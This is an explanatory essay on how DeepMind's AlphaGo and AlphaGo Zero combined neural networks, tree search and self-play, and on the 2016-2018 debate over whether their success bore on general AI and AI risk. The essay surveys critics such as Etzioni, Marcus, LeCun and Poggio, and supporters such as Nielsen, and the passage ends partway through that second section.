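# What AlphaGo showed about general intelligence: the dismissals of 2016 to 2018 and their bearing on AI risk

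## How AlphaGo worked and what it was built to do

AlphaGo is a family of computer programs that DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google, built to play the board game Go. The programs beat the European champion in October 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in May 2017. In the argument over these victories, many researchers and journalists held that a program that could only play one board game showed nothing about general intelligence, and some added that it gave no reason to worry about where AI was heading. Others saw the way DeepMind had built it as a sign of what was coming. Judging between these views requires knowing what the program did and what its builders had to supply.

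### The game

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A stone, or a connected group of stones, is removed from the board once it has no empty point next to it. Each player tries to finish with more of the board than the opponent. White moves second and gets extra points in compensation, 7.5 under the rules AlphaGo trained on. Both players see the whole board at all times, which makes Go a game of *perfect information*, and the game involves no chance.

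In principle, a computer could find the best move by following every line of play to its end, but Go has far too many lines. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. That comes to 250^150 sequences, or roughly 10^360. The same calculation for chess, with 35 moves per position and 80 moves per game, gives about 10^123. That is also too many to search, but chess programs could stop early and score the position with a handwritten formula. Nobody had found a formula that worked for Go, where a player can give up a whole group of stones and win the game elsewhere on the board.

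The best Go programs before AlphaGo relied on *Monte Carlo tree search*, which looks ahead by sampling possible continuations instead of listing them all. They played like strong amateurs. The leading program, Crazy Stone, still needed several free moves at the start to compete with professionals, according to *AlphaGo is born* (2016), a researcher's blog post from the day DeepMind announced its result. The post fairly described AlphaGo as the existing search method combined with deep learning.

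### Two networks and a search

Go is too large to search exhaustively because each turn offers too many moves and a game lasts too many turns. DeepMind trained a neural network for each problem. (A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts.) The *policy network* gives each legal move in a position a probability of being worth playing, so that the search can ignore most moves. The *value network* estimates who will win from a position, so that the search can stop well before the end of the game.

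The team first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from some 160,000 games on an internet Go server. After three weeks of training on 50 graphics processors, the network predicted the human's move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

Predicting a human's move and winning the game are different goals, so the second stage was *self-play*. A copy of the policy network played about 1.3 million games in one day against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and no reward before the end of the game. The mathematics is almost the same as in the first stage. Each imitation update adjusts the weights to make the human's move more probable. Self-play updates do the same for the program's own move but multiply the adjustment by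 the game's result, so moves from won games become more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The new network beat the old one in more than 80% of their games. Without any lookahead, it also beat Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, in 85% of games.

That +1 or −1 is the program's *objective*, the quantity AlphaGo was built and trained to maximise. The margin of victory doesn't affect it, so a half-point win is worth as much as a large one.

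The team trained the value network third, at first on complete human games. The network memorised these games, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same final result, so identifying the game was enough to predict the winner. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then used self-play to generate over 30 million new positions, each from a separate game. After training on these, the two errors were almost equal (0.226 and 0.234).

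Good human players make the same kind of judgment as the value network. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, pointed out in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) that good players stop a game dozens of moves before its formal end because both can see at a glance who has won.

AlphaGo's search combined these parts in repeated *simulations*. Each simulation started from the current position and chose moves for both sides in turn until it reached a new position. There the policy network supplied probabilities for the next moves, and the program estimated who was winning in two ways. One estimate came from the value network, and the other from a *rollout*, a very fast game to the end in which a much cruder policy chose the moves for both sides. The crude policy matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it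 needed two microseconds per move, compared with three milliseconds for the full network. AlphaGo averaged the two estimates with equal weight and used the result to update its evaluation of every move along the path.

In its real matches, AlphaGo guided its search with the policy network from the imitation stage, although the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because humans choose a more varied set of promising moves, which gives the search more options to explore. Self-play contributed to AlphaGo's match play through the value network.

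### How the search chose where to look

At each step of a simulation the search follows the move with the highest score. In simplified form:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through this move. P is the probability that the policy network assigned to the move. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, and n is how many of those chose this move. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second adds a bonus for moves that the policy network gave a high probability but few simulations have tried. The bonus shrinks as n grows.

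Suppose c = 1 and N = 100, with two candidate moves. The numbers are illustrative and come from no real game.

| Move | Q | P | n | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.40 | 80 | 0.40 × 10 / 81 = 0.049 | 0.569 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.20 × 10 / 21 = 0.095 | 0.595 |

Move A has the better average and the policy network rated it twice as highly, but the search tries B next because 20 simulations are weak evidence that B is worse. If B's average stays at 0.50, nine more simulations erase its advantage and the search returns to A. If one of those nine finds a good line of play, B's average rises and the search keeps exploring it. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, which at this point would still be A.

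(In the example Q is a winning chance between 0 and 1. The real program kept it between −1 and +1, and for its first professional match c was 5.)

This selectivity let AlphaGo examine thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had examined against the world champion Garry Kasparov.

### Where the rules of Go come in

The networks produce only estimates, but the search also needs the exact position that follows when a move a is played in a position s. Silver and colleagues wrote this as a function, f(s, a). For Go, f is a short piece of ordinary code that places a stone, removes any captured stones and switches the turn to the other player. It takes very little compute to run. A program like this, which computes exactly what follows from any action, is called a *perfect simulator*.

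During a match, AlphaGo applied the rules at every step down the search tree and at every move of every rollout. It also used them to determine which moves were legal and who had won a finished game. In training, all the self-play took place inside the simulator, including the 30 million games used to train the value network. Only the imitation stage could have worked without the simulator, and even there the program computed some of the policy network's inputs by playing moves forward under the rules. These inputs recorded, for example, how many empty neighbours a stone would have after a given move, or whether a particular capturing sequence would succeed.

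AlphaGo's simulator could compute the position that would follow from any move by the opponent, but it could not predict which move a human would choose. For that, the search used AlphaGo's own networks, in effect assuming that the opponent would choose moves as AlphaGo would.

The team's internal tournament gives a rough indication of how much lookahead added to AlphaGo's strength. It used Elo ratings, on which a 230-point gap means the stronger side wins about 79% of games. The full program on one machine scored 2,890, while the policy network alone, choosing moves without search, scored 1,517. At that gap, the policy network would be expected to win fewer than one game in a thousand against the full program. So much of AlphaGo's strength came from pairing its networks with an exact model of what each move would do that it would be a mistake to call it just a neural network that plays Go.

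### The matches

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion, whom it beat 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016. Fan Hui also won two of five informal games played at a faster pace, which most headlines left out.

AlphaGo became famous in March 2016, when it played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in Seoul. The first game was on 9 March, and AlphaGo won the match 4–1 (British Go Association, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*). It lost only the fourth game. The fifth was close until the very end, according to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). The version that played Lee had larger networks than the one that beat Fan Hui, and its value network had learned from games that AlphaGo played using search.

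In May 2017 a later version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in Wuzhen, China. Google's *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game* (2017) recorded that AlphaGo, now running on a single machine, won the opening game on 23 May by half a point. AlphaGo's objective was to win by any margin, so the narrow result is weak evidence of how close Ke Jie came to winning. The American Go Association (2017) reported AlphaGo's win in the third game, on 27 May, which completed a 3–0 sweep.

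| Version | Results | Human games in training | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui 5–0 (October 2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol 4–1 (March 2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Top professionals online 60–0 (January 2017); Ke Jie 3–0 (May 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Lee 100–0; AlphaGo Master 89–11 (published October 2017) | No | 5,185 |

### AlphaGo Zero

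The last row of the table is a different kind of result because AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it began with random weights, so its first games were nonsense, and learned only by playing itself. The team also simplified the design. They replaced the separate policy and value networks with one network that had two outputs, removed the rollouts, and limited the input to the stones on the board and the recent history of play.

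What made this work was moving the search inside the training loop. For every position in a self-play game, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations. The search starts from the network's own move probabilities, p, and ends with a better set, π, based on how often it visited each move. The game eventually produces a winner, z. Training then adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and the network's forecast of the result, v, moves towards z. Written as a quantity to minimise:

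loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. After an update, the network can produce probabilities closer to the search's without searching. The next search starts from these improved probabilities and finds stronger moves, and the cycle repeats without human involvement.

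After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that same version 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match, using four of Google's specialised chips against its opponent's 48. A larger network that trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. All these games were against other programs, though the team anchored the ratings to the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches because ratings from games between related versions of a program come out too high.

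The team also trained a second network of identical design to imitate human players, which helps show what the human games had contributed. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero's network had also learned to play well without lookahead. It rated 3,055 that way, not far below the complete program that had beaten Fan Hui, although it reached that level by training on the output of millions of searches.

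### The trained program and the learning method

AlphaGo was *narrow AI*, meaning a system that performs one task or a small family of tasks. It was narrow even within Go. Its value network had learned the game with 7.5 points of compensation for White, so to test it in handicap games the team had to devise a non-standard handicap that kept those points in place. *General AI*, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is a system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Nobody in the dispute claimed that AlphaGo was one. Google's post after the Seoul match, *What we learned in Seoul with AlphaGo*, said such a machine was "a long way" off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that general AI could be catastrophic, wrote in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI".

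The disagreement begins with the word "AlphaGo", which people used for both the *trained program* and the *learning method*. The trained program is the finished system, with its learned weights, that played Lee Sedol. The learning method is the procedure that produced those weights, which someone can run again on Go or on another task. Jang ran it again when he rebuilt AlphaGo, and he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that work that once took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing.

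Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero that would have to be replaced for the system to learn a different game of the same type: the rules, the scoring system for finished games, the 19 × 19 shape of the input, and the fact that a Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected. The rest of the procedure was not specific to Go. DeepMind soon replaced these parts for chess and shogi in a program called AlphaZero. The approach was still limited because it used the rules as a perfect simulator of the game, and the team described it as most directly suited to two-player games of perfect information in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

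The argument about intelligence was tied to one about *existential risk from AI*, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's control over its future. The people who worried about this risk in 2016 had general AI in mind, and a Go program threatens nobody. "AlphaGo can only play Go" is true of the trained program, but it doesn't tell us what the learning method would produce in other domains, how many years it would take to get from such methods to general AI, or how dangerous general AI would be.

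## The case that AlphaGo said nothing about general intelligence

A short version of the dismissal appeared before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Soon after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, Business Insider's *Google's Go win was a massive step forward for AI* quoted Martin Müller, who researches board-game programs at the University of Alberta. He contrasted AlphaGo with the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films: "it's not Skynet - it's a Go program." The reporter added that even a win over Lee would mean only that the program was extremely good at Go.

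After the Seoul match, other writers listed things AlphaGo could not do. Loukides and Lorica, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, an overview for the technology publisher O'Reilly, pointed out that it could not play chess "even on a basic level". It also could not play *Jeopardy!*, the quiz show at which IBM's Watson had beaten the human champions in 2011. But they also asked whether "the same general approach" could master chess, and answered "Probably."

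In the Los Angeles Times' *A computer is now the Master of Go*, the columnist Michael Hiltzik said he wanted to see a computer win at poker, which he considered harder because players hide their cards and bluff. He admitted that computers were already getting better at it. By July 2017 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI hype, was counting poker among the games that AI had mastered, in a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *Gary Marcus is skeptical of AI, however...we need a new funding paradigm* (2017). This did not persuade him that AI was general, because the technology still struggled outside games.

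### Specialised tools win at well-defined tasks

*Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (Littman, 2016), a Scientific American blog post published on 18 March, argued that AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol was no sign of anything broader. A list of games that AlphaGo couldn't play doesn't establish this, because it shows only that AlphaGo was narrow, which nobody disputed.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, wrote that humans are good at too many things to be the best at any one of them. His premise was that when two otherwise equal devices compete at a task, the more streamlined one wins, because abilities the task doesn't need are overhead. A handaxe, for example, digs up roots better than a hand does but can't hold a spear, and a hoe digs better than a handaxe but cuts wood worse.

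Littman cited records to show how far machines can exceed people. The deepest anyone has swum unaided is 331 feet. With fins, weights and inflatable bags the record is 702 feet, and people in machines have reached the bottom of the ocean, 5.9 miles down. Computers had stored 13 trillion digits of pi, while the human record for memorising them was 70,000. Littman therefore expected special-purpose machines to overtake people wherever a goal can be stated precisely, and few goals are as precise as winning at Go.

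Littman didn't put the consequence in terms of probability, but it is easy to see that way. A win is evidence that the winner is general only if a general system was more likely to win than a specialised one:

P(win | general) / P(win | specialised) > 1

If Littman's premise is right, the ratio is below 1 for any well-defined task, so a superhuman result at Go should make an observer slightly more confident that the machine is specialised.

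This is a good argument about finished machines, but it ignores how they are made. People used the same general ability to make the handaxe, the hoe and the diving machine. If one learning method could produce a specialised winner for task after task, the method would be worth worrying or getting excited about, even though each winner would be as narrow as Littman said.

### Crossing the street and making an omelet

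Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued more often than anyone that AlphaGo's abilities were narrow. During the Seoul match he told *Nature* that people see a program beat a world champion and conclude that it can do anything. His answer, which the Los Angeles Times repeated, was that AlphaGo's technique was not broadly applicable and that general AI was "a long, long way" off.

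He made the argument most fully that October, in Scientific American's *AI Is not out to Get Us*. He said that variety marks human intelligence, since the same person can play Go, cross the street and "make a decent omelet". AI research, he said, had so far produced only "narrow savants" that did one little thing extremely well. In January 2017 he said that his six-year-old son was a lot smarter than AlphaGo because the boy could cross the street, "more or less" (quoted in Webb, 2017, *What AI needs is a dose of realism*).

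Beating the best humans at Go doesn't show that a machine can do anything else as well as a toddler. We can safely assume that a human Go champion also reads, cooks and crosses roads, because these abilities come together in people, but we can't assume the same of a machine built only for Go. Loukides and Lorica added that a task people find easier than Go can even be harder for a machine. Few three-year-olds can play Go, but all of them recognise their parents, and they learn to do so without a large set of labelled photographs.

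Etzioni also objected to how AlphaGo learned. It needed 30 million positions to learn the right moves, he told Scientific American, while a student preparing for an exam can't look through 30 million old exams marked "successful" or "not successful". Students learn from advice, conversation and books, and no program could read a chapter and answer questions about it, as a 10-year-old can.

Only the imitation stage used the 30 million positions, and AlphaGo Zero dropped that stage a year after the interview. This only partly weakens the objection, because AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run alone took 4.9 million games. A person who played eight one-hour games a day would need almost 1,700 years to play that many. Etzioni was wrong if he meant that the method needed human examples, but right that it learned very differently from a student.

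### The human share of the work

Etzioni argued that AlphaGo's victory belonged largely to people. At a conference in May 2016, he said that humans had built its neural networks and decided which data to feed them. "Machine learning is still 99% human work," he concluded (Vanian 2016, *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still A Work In Progress*, *Fortune*).

He cited no measurement for this number, which is probably best read as "nearly all", but there is a real argument behind it. Someone at DeepMind had to pick Go, see that it divided into choosing moves and judging positions, design a network for each, and define winning as the objective. A general AI would have to do much of this itself when it met a new problem. AlphaGo did none of it, so its victory was not evidence that machines could do it.

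Etzioni repeated the 99 per cent figure at another conference, probably in March 2018. According to MIT Technology Review, he distinguished intelligence from autonomy there, saying that an AI system could be very intelligent at one task but have too little autonomy to take on many broad problems. He also said that all the data in machine learning needed labels supplied by people. AlphaGo Zero had already made that claim out of date for Go. People still chose the game and designed the learning procedure, but their share of the work had shrunk from one version to the next, so a fixed figure of 99 per cent was misleading.

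Etzioni's online answer, *The Pitfalls of Deep Learning*, criticized the technique itself. He called deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, "merely a tool for classifying items into categories" or for fitting curves to data. He counted board positions among the things it had classified well. His description fairly describes AlphaGo's two networks taken separately, but it leaves out the search and the self-play.

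### Programs that do not add up

Tomaso Poggio, a neuroscientist whose programme at MIT had helped train Demis Hassabis, argued at a conference in 2017 that nobody knew how to make a general intelligence. According to MIT Technology Review, he said that "gluing together" narrow programs, such as those that play games or label images, would not produce one. The magazine gave the example of a self-driving car that also played Go, which would bring general AI no closer.

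Poggio gave little reason for this in his reported remarks, but Loukides and Lorica had already argued for the same claim. A self-driving car recognises obstacles, reasons about traffic rules and plans a route. Engineers could add a bot that recommends restaurants and another that plays chess with the passengers. The car still couldn't lay out a garden, because each part solves only the problem its designers built it for. Loukides and Lorica argued that a general intelligence needs its abilities to be integrated, and that adding more abilities doesn't integrate them.

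This argument is convincing against a plan to reach general AI by building many separate systems like AlphaGo. It is less convincing if one system is expected to learn many tasks together, because the training itself might integrate them. Neither Poggio nor Loukides and Lorica showed that it couldn't.

Poggio went further than the point about gluing when he was asked whether recent successes were getting AI closer to human intelligence. He answered, "I don't think so." He noted that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic in the 1950s, so it was not new for machines to beat people at a specialised task. He expected the next breakthroughs to come from neuroscience. He denied that AlphaGo was even a step towards general AI, which is a stronger claim than saying that general AI is far away. The narrowness of the finished programs isn't enough to support the stronger claim.

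### Meaning and the body

In *Why AlphaGo Is Not AI*, a 2016 guest essay in IEEE Spectrum, Novaquark founder Jean-Christophe Baillie granted that what counts as AI is partly a matter of definition and that deep learning had solved hard problems. But he answered "Not quite" to the question of whether such methods would lead to general AI. He argued that a general AI has to make sense of the world for itself and develop its own meaning for whatever it encounters, whereas designers provided all the meaning in the programs of 2016. He thought no number of extra skills would give AlphaGo this ability.

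Synced's *Why AlphaGo is not AI*, a summary of the essay, traces the idea to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named it the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Suppose you try to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols you don't understand, and you never reach anything outside the dictionary. Similarly, the grid of numbers AlphaGo received stood for stones, and +1 stood for victory, because people at DeepMind had decided so.

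Baillie divided the problem of meaning into four parts, according to Synced. A system must structure the information it receives, which deep learning does well. It must also link that structure to the world, and Baillie thought this required a body, because a system builds its notion of things by learning to control its limbs and seeing what its movements change. It must align its meanings with those of others, as children do when they acquire a language and a culture. Finally, it needs a reason to act, such as a built-in curiosity that rewards it for learning quickly. Baillie summed up this view in the slogan that there is no AI without robotics.

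AlphaGo at most dealt with the first of these, so if Baillie was right, it was not on a path to general AI. But he would have had to say the same of any program without a body, whatever it could do. He based his conclusion on a theory of meaning and hardly at all on the match in Seoul, and no victory at a board game could have counted against it. Someone who doubts that intelligence needs a body has no reason to accept his conclusion.

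### Whether the technique would leave the game world

In early 2016, when AlphaGo had beaten only the European champion, Fan Hui, Marcus, who taught at New York University, noted that Fan ranked 633rd in the world. In a post quoted by Business Insider, he wrote that the "real question" was whether the technology could be "taken out of the game world and into the real world". He left open this question about the learning method, which experiments could settle.

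Two years later, Marcus offered evidence in *Deep Learning* that the answer might be no. Some of the evidence concerned an earlier DeepMind system that had learned many Atari video games with the same training settings and no advance knowledge of the rules. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A widely watched video credited the system with realising that the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus denied that it had any idea of a tunnel or a wall. Researchers at the company Vicarious had trained a more efficient successor on *Breakout*, and it failed when they changed the game slightly, for example by moving the paddle to a different height or putting a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus reported that his own company had found something similar with a slalom game.

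Marcus also argued that people can learn a concept from very little. Someone told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can say at once whether they have any. Deep learning had no way to learn from a definition like that and worked best with thousands, millions or billions of examples. Marcus did not want researchers to abandon deep learning, but he concluded that they must supplement it with other techniques if they were aiming for general AI.

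The *Breakout* result is the best experimental evidence in the case, because it shows that even a small change to the game could make a trained network fail. It is evidence about transfer, meaning whether what a system has learned in one setting still works in another. It does not test whether the same method could learn the altered game from scratch, and the range of Atari games the method had already learned suggests that it often could.

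John Langford, a machine learning researcher at Microsoft, also had doubts about the method. In a post of 14 March 2016, included in Langford, Meyer and Guzdial's *The Solution to AI, What Real Researchers Do* (2016), he noted that Monte Carlo tree search had worked unusually well in Go for a decade, so it was unclear whether AlphaGo's algorithm would extend to board games where that search worked badly.

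His larger worry was exploration. The Atari system mostly chose the action that looked best and occasionally tried another at random. Langford suspected that this was why its results were unimpressive on about a quarter of the games. He thought it could find rewards close to what it was already doing, but not those that came only after a long series of unrewarded steps. Researchers knew of far more efficient exploration strategies, but these kept a table of separate situations, which is impractical when there are too many to list. Langford thought exploration was one of several major problems separating existing methods from what he would call real AI.

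### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, recommended Langford's post as "words of wisdom". His own best-known statement also answered an overclaim. Someone on the technology site Slashdot had written that AlphaGo proved true AI needed no big new breakthroughs, and LeCun called this "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong" in a Facebook post that Information Age's *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief* quoted at length.

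LeCun compared three kinds of learning. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples that come with the right answer, as AlphaGo's policy network did when it learned to predict human moves. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards, as AlphaGo did in self-play. In unsupervised learning, it finds structure in data that has neither answers nor rewards, and LeCun held that most human and animal learning is of this kind. If intelligence were a cake, he wrote, unsupervised learning would be the cake, supervised learning the icing, and reinforcement learning the cherry on top. Researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry but not the cake, and he added that there might be other obstacles they didn't yet know about.

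AlphaGo fits the analogy closely, because nothing in its training resembled the way a baby learns how objects behave by watching them. LeCun could therefore admire the program and still think that it didn't address the largest problem. His claim was about which learning methods were missing, and therefore how far off general AI was. The Information Age headline presented it as a judgment of AlphaGo's victory.

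LeCun's March post already contained the cake analogy, although Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) dates it to a conference in December 2016. He was still revising it in 2019. The proportions were his judgment, and he gave no measurements for them in the post. The analogy is still more useful than Poggio's dismissal, because LeCun specified what was missing, and later research could show whether adding it made the difference he expected.

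In another post, on 12 March 2016, LeCun congratulated DeepMind and asked whether it could do the same "purely through reinforcement learning", without first training on human games. Netimperative took this as a criticism of AlphaGo for copying people. If it was, it stopped applying 19 months later, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. LeCun's cake argument still applied, because AlphaGo Zero had removed only the supervised learning, which was the icing in his analogy.

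### The precedent of Deep Blue and Watson

Many people doubted AlphaGo's importance without relying on a theory of intelligence, because they had seen computers win at games before. *The Dream of AI Is Alive in Go* (Chen, Sinofsky and Chokshi, 2016), a podcast published by the investment firm a16z on 11 March 2016, during the Seoul match, begins by observing that people get excited whenever a computer wins at checkers, chess or *Jeopardy!*, and then nothing "big" happens towards general AI. Two of the speakers had lived through the last "AI winter", a period when enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed.

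Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with a lot of specialised knowledge of chess strategy and an encyclopedic knowledge of openings, as Loukides and Lorica described it. That knowledge was no use for any other task. Robohub's *Why football not chess is the true final frontier* says researchers then looked for a different kind of challenge and chose robot football. Writing after AlphaGo's win, Robohub made the same case for physical tasks.

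IBM tried harder to find other uses for Watson. It adapted the program for medicine, but people still had to tune Watson for each new domain. Business Insider, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that by early 2016 Watson was struggling to meet IBM's revenue goals. Poor sales are weak evidence about how general a technology is, but they did show that a program could win on television and still be far from a useful product.

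The argument is inductive. Earlier famous victories had not led to general AI, so this one probably wouldn't either. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for forecasting from a short run of similar cases, gives a rough sense of how strong this argument is. After n cases that all went the same way, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that the next will too. Counting checkers, chess and *Jeopardy!*, n is 3, so the chance that AlphaGo would also not lead to general AI is 4/5. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that three disappointments justify considerable doubt and fall well short of showing that AlphaGo meant nothing.

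The induction is most open to attack where the formula treats the cases as alike. Deep Blue's builders wrote much of its chess knowledge by hand, while most of AlphaGo's knowledge of good play was learned. Loukides and Lorica accepted that AlphaGo had "a more general architecture", though they thought that a lot of hand-crafted knowledge had still gone into it. If the earlier victories brought general intelligence no closer because the winning systems were useless for anything else, the induction extends to AlphaGo only if its system was useless for anything else too. Chen and colleagues left that open, asking "Is this time different?" and "How do we know?"

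### Who claimed what

Of the researchers here, only Littman discussed nothing beyond the program's narrowness. He made no forecast about general AI and mentioned the apocalypse only in his title. Business Insider's reporter and Hiltzik, in his poker challenge, also discussed only what the program could do. Marcus began with a question about the method and later made claims about it. Langford, Baillie and LeCun judged where the methods could lead, which one program's narrowness can't establish by itself. Etzioni moved between all four subjects, sometimes in a single interview, and Poggio made the most sweeping claims. LeCun's April 2017 remarks about how far away general AI is and about robots taking over come from *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017).

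| Speaker | Date | Statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller | Early 2016 | AlphaGo is a Go program, not Skynet | Trained program; risk |
| Business Insider's reporter | Early 2016 | Beating Lee would only show skill at Go | Trained program |
| Marcus | Early 2016 | Can the technology leave the game world? | Learning method |
| Chen and colleagues | 11 March 2016 | Nothing "big" followed earlier victories | Distance |
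| LeCun | 12 March 2016 | Can it learn without human games? | Learning method |
| LeCun | March 2016 | Nobody knows how to make the cake | Learning method; distance |
| Langford | 14 March 2016 | The algorithm may not extend, and real AI needs more | Learning method; distance |
| Etzioni | March 2016 | The technique is not broadly applicable, and general AI is far off | Learning method; distance |
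| Hiltzik | March 2016 | Let's see it win at poker | Trained program |
| Littman | 18 March 2016 | Specialised machines win at well-defined tasks | Trained program |
| Baillie | Spring 2016 | The designer supplies all the meaning | Trained program; learning method |
| Etzioni | 23 May 2016 | Machine learning is 99% human work | Learning method |
| Loukides and Lorica | 2016 | It can't play chess, and narrow programs don't add up | Trained program; distance |
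| Etzioni | October 2016 | AI has produced "narrow savants"; human-level AI is at least 25 years away; fears are overblown | Trained program; distance; risk |
| Etzioni | January 2017 | A six-year-old is smarter than AlphaGo; those who fear AI lack data | Trained program; risk |
| LeCun | April 2017 | Human-level AI is decades away, and a robot takeover is less likely still | Distance; risk |
| Marcus | July 2017 | AI has mastered games but struggles in the real world | Learning method; distance |
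| Poggio | 2017 | These systems are "pretty dumb" and bring general AI no closer; Stephen Hawking's warning is "just hype" | Trained program; distance; risk |
| Marcus | 2018 | Deep learning transfers poorly and needs other techniques | Learning method |
| Etzioni | Probably March 2018 | Today's systems are "AI savants" that depend on human labour | Trained program; learning method |

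## The case that AlphaGo was evidence about general AI

During the Seoul match, Chen and colleagues asked whether AlphaGo was different from Deep Blue. Later that month, in the Quanta Magazine column *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, the computer scientist Michael Nielsen argued that it was. He set aside the usual reasons for being impressed, that Go is harder than chess and that experts had expected to wait another ten years, because neither shows whether AlphaGo's techniques are useful for anything else.

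### What Deep Blue's programmers wrote and AlphaGo learned

Nielsen's argument depends on how each program judged a position. Beginners at chess learn that a rook is worth five pawns and a bishop three. Deep Blue used a far more elaborate version of this idea, a formula with more than 8,000 factors. One factor lowered the value of a rook stuck behind a pawn of its own colour, but by less if the pawn could get out of the way by capturing something. This detail has no obvious use outside chess, though it was crucial in the second game against Kasparov, according to the Deep Blue team's technical paper.

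Go players can't write down their judgments in this way. They say that a position has "good shape" but can't define it. AlphaGo's networks learned a function that does a similar job, and Nielsen called this "bottling" something very like intuition. He thought it mattered because the same kind of network had already done this in other areas. DeepMind's earlier system had learned 49 Atari games, whereas the Deep Blue approach would have needed a programmer to work out a strategy for each one. In 2015 Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge had used a network to learn a painter's style and apply it to a photograph, making the Eiffel Tower look like a van Gogh. Nielsen therefore saw AlphaGo as the "leading edge" of a wider development, not a revolution by itself. His claim is about the learning method, so Littman's argument about specialised tools doesn't apply to it.

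Nielsen also warned against concluding that computers had mastered all of thinking because they already had logic and now seemed to have intuition. He called this a fallacy, because "intuition" is one word for many different mental activities and networks might be no good at some of them. He added that these networks were poorly understood. In 2014 researchers had altered images so slightly that a person could see no difference, and an excellent image-recognition network then got them wrong.

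The neuroscientist Christof Koch made a bolder claim in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. He thought self-play might be the "beating heart of any intelligent system", so he expected more from AlphaGo than from Deep Blue, which IBM had retired soon after its match. He gave little support for this view beyond AlphaGo's own improvement. Self-play also requires a way to determine who won, which few tasks outside games have.

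DeepMind's Hassabis argued at an AI conference that AlphaGo represented more general progress than Deep Blue and that its techniques were general-purpose, according to Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an analysis that appeared the day before the Seoul match. Brundage thought the truth was messier, because David Silver and Aja Huang, two of AlphaGo's leading developers, knew a great deal about Go and Go programs, and their knowledge had shaped the choice of networks and the order of training. Part of the search also used handmade Go features. Brundage would have been more impressed if DeepMind had applied its existing Atari algorithm to Go and got the same result.

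He also distinguished general approaches for building narrow systems, on which researchers had made progress, from a general approach for building general systems, which he thought would require, among other things, transfer from one task to another. Many people on both sides missed this distinction. In his view, research on general systems had not yet had a breakthrough comparable to AlphaGo. DeepMind's claim was fair as a claim about the first kind of approach, but people who took it as a claim about the second read too much into it.

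### Old techniques and a surprising result

Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, saw the age of AlphaGo's parts as a point in its favor, though many people would count it against the program. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) quoted him after the match as saying that "from 10,000 feet there isn't anything really radically new" in the design. Conn dated the idea of searching a tree of moves to 1913, neural networks and evaluation functions to the 1940s, and reinforcement learning to the 1950s. By 1959 Arthur Samuel had combined such techniques in a program that learned checkers. Rollouts, the newest ingredient, were at least a decade old.

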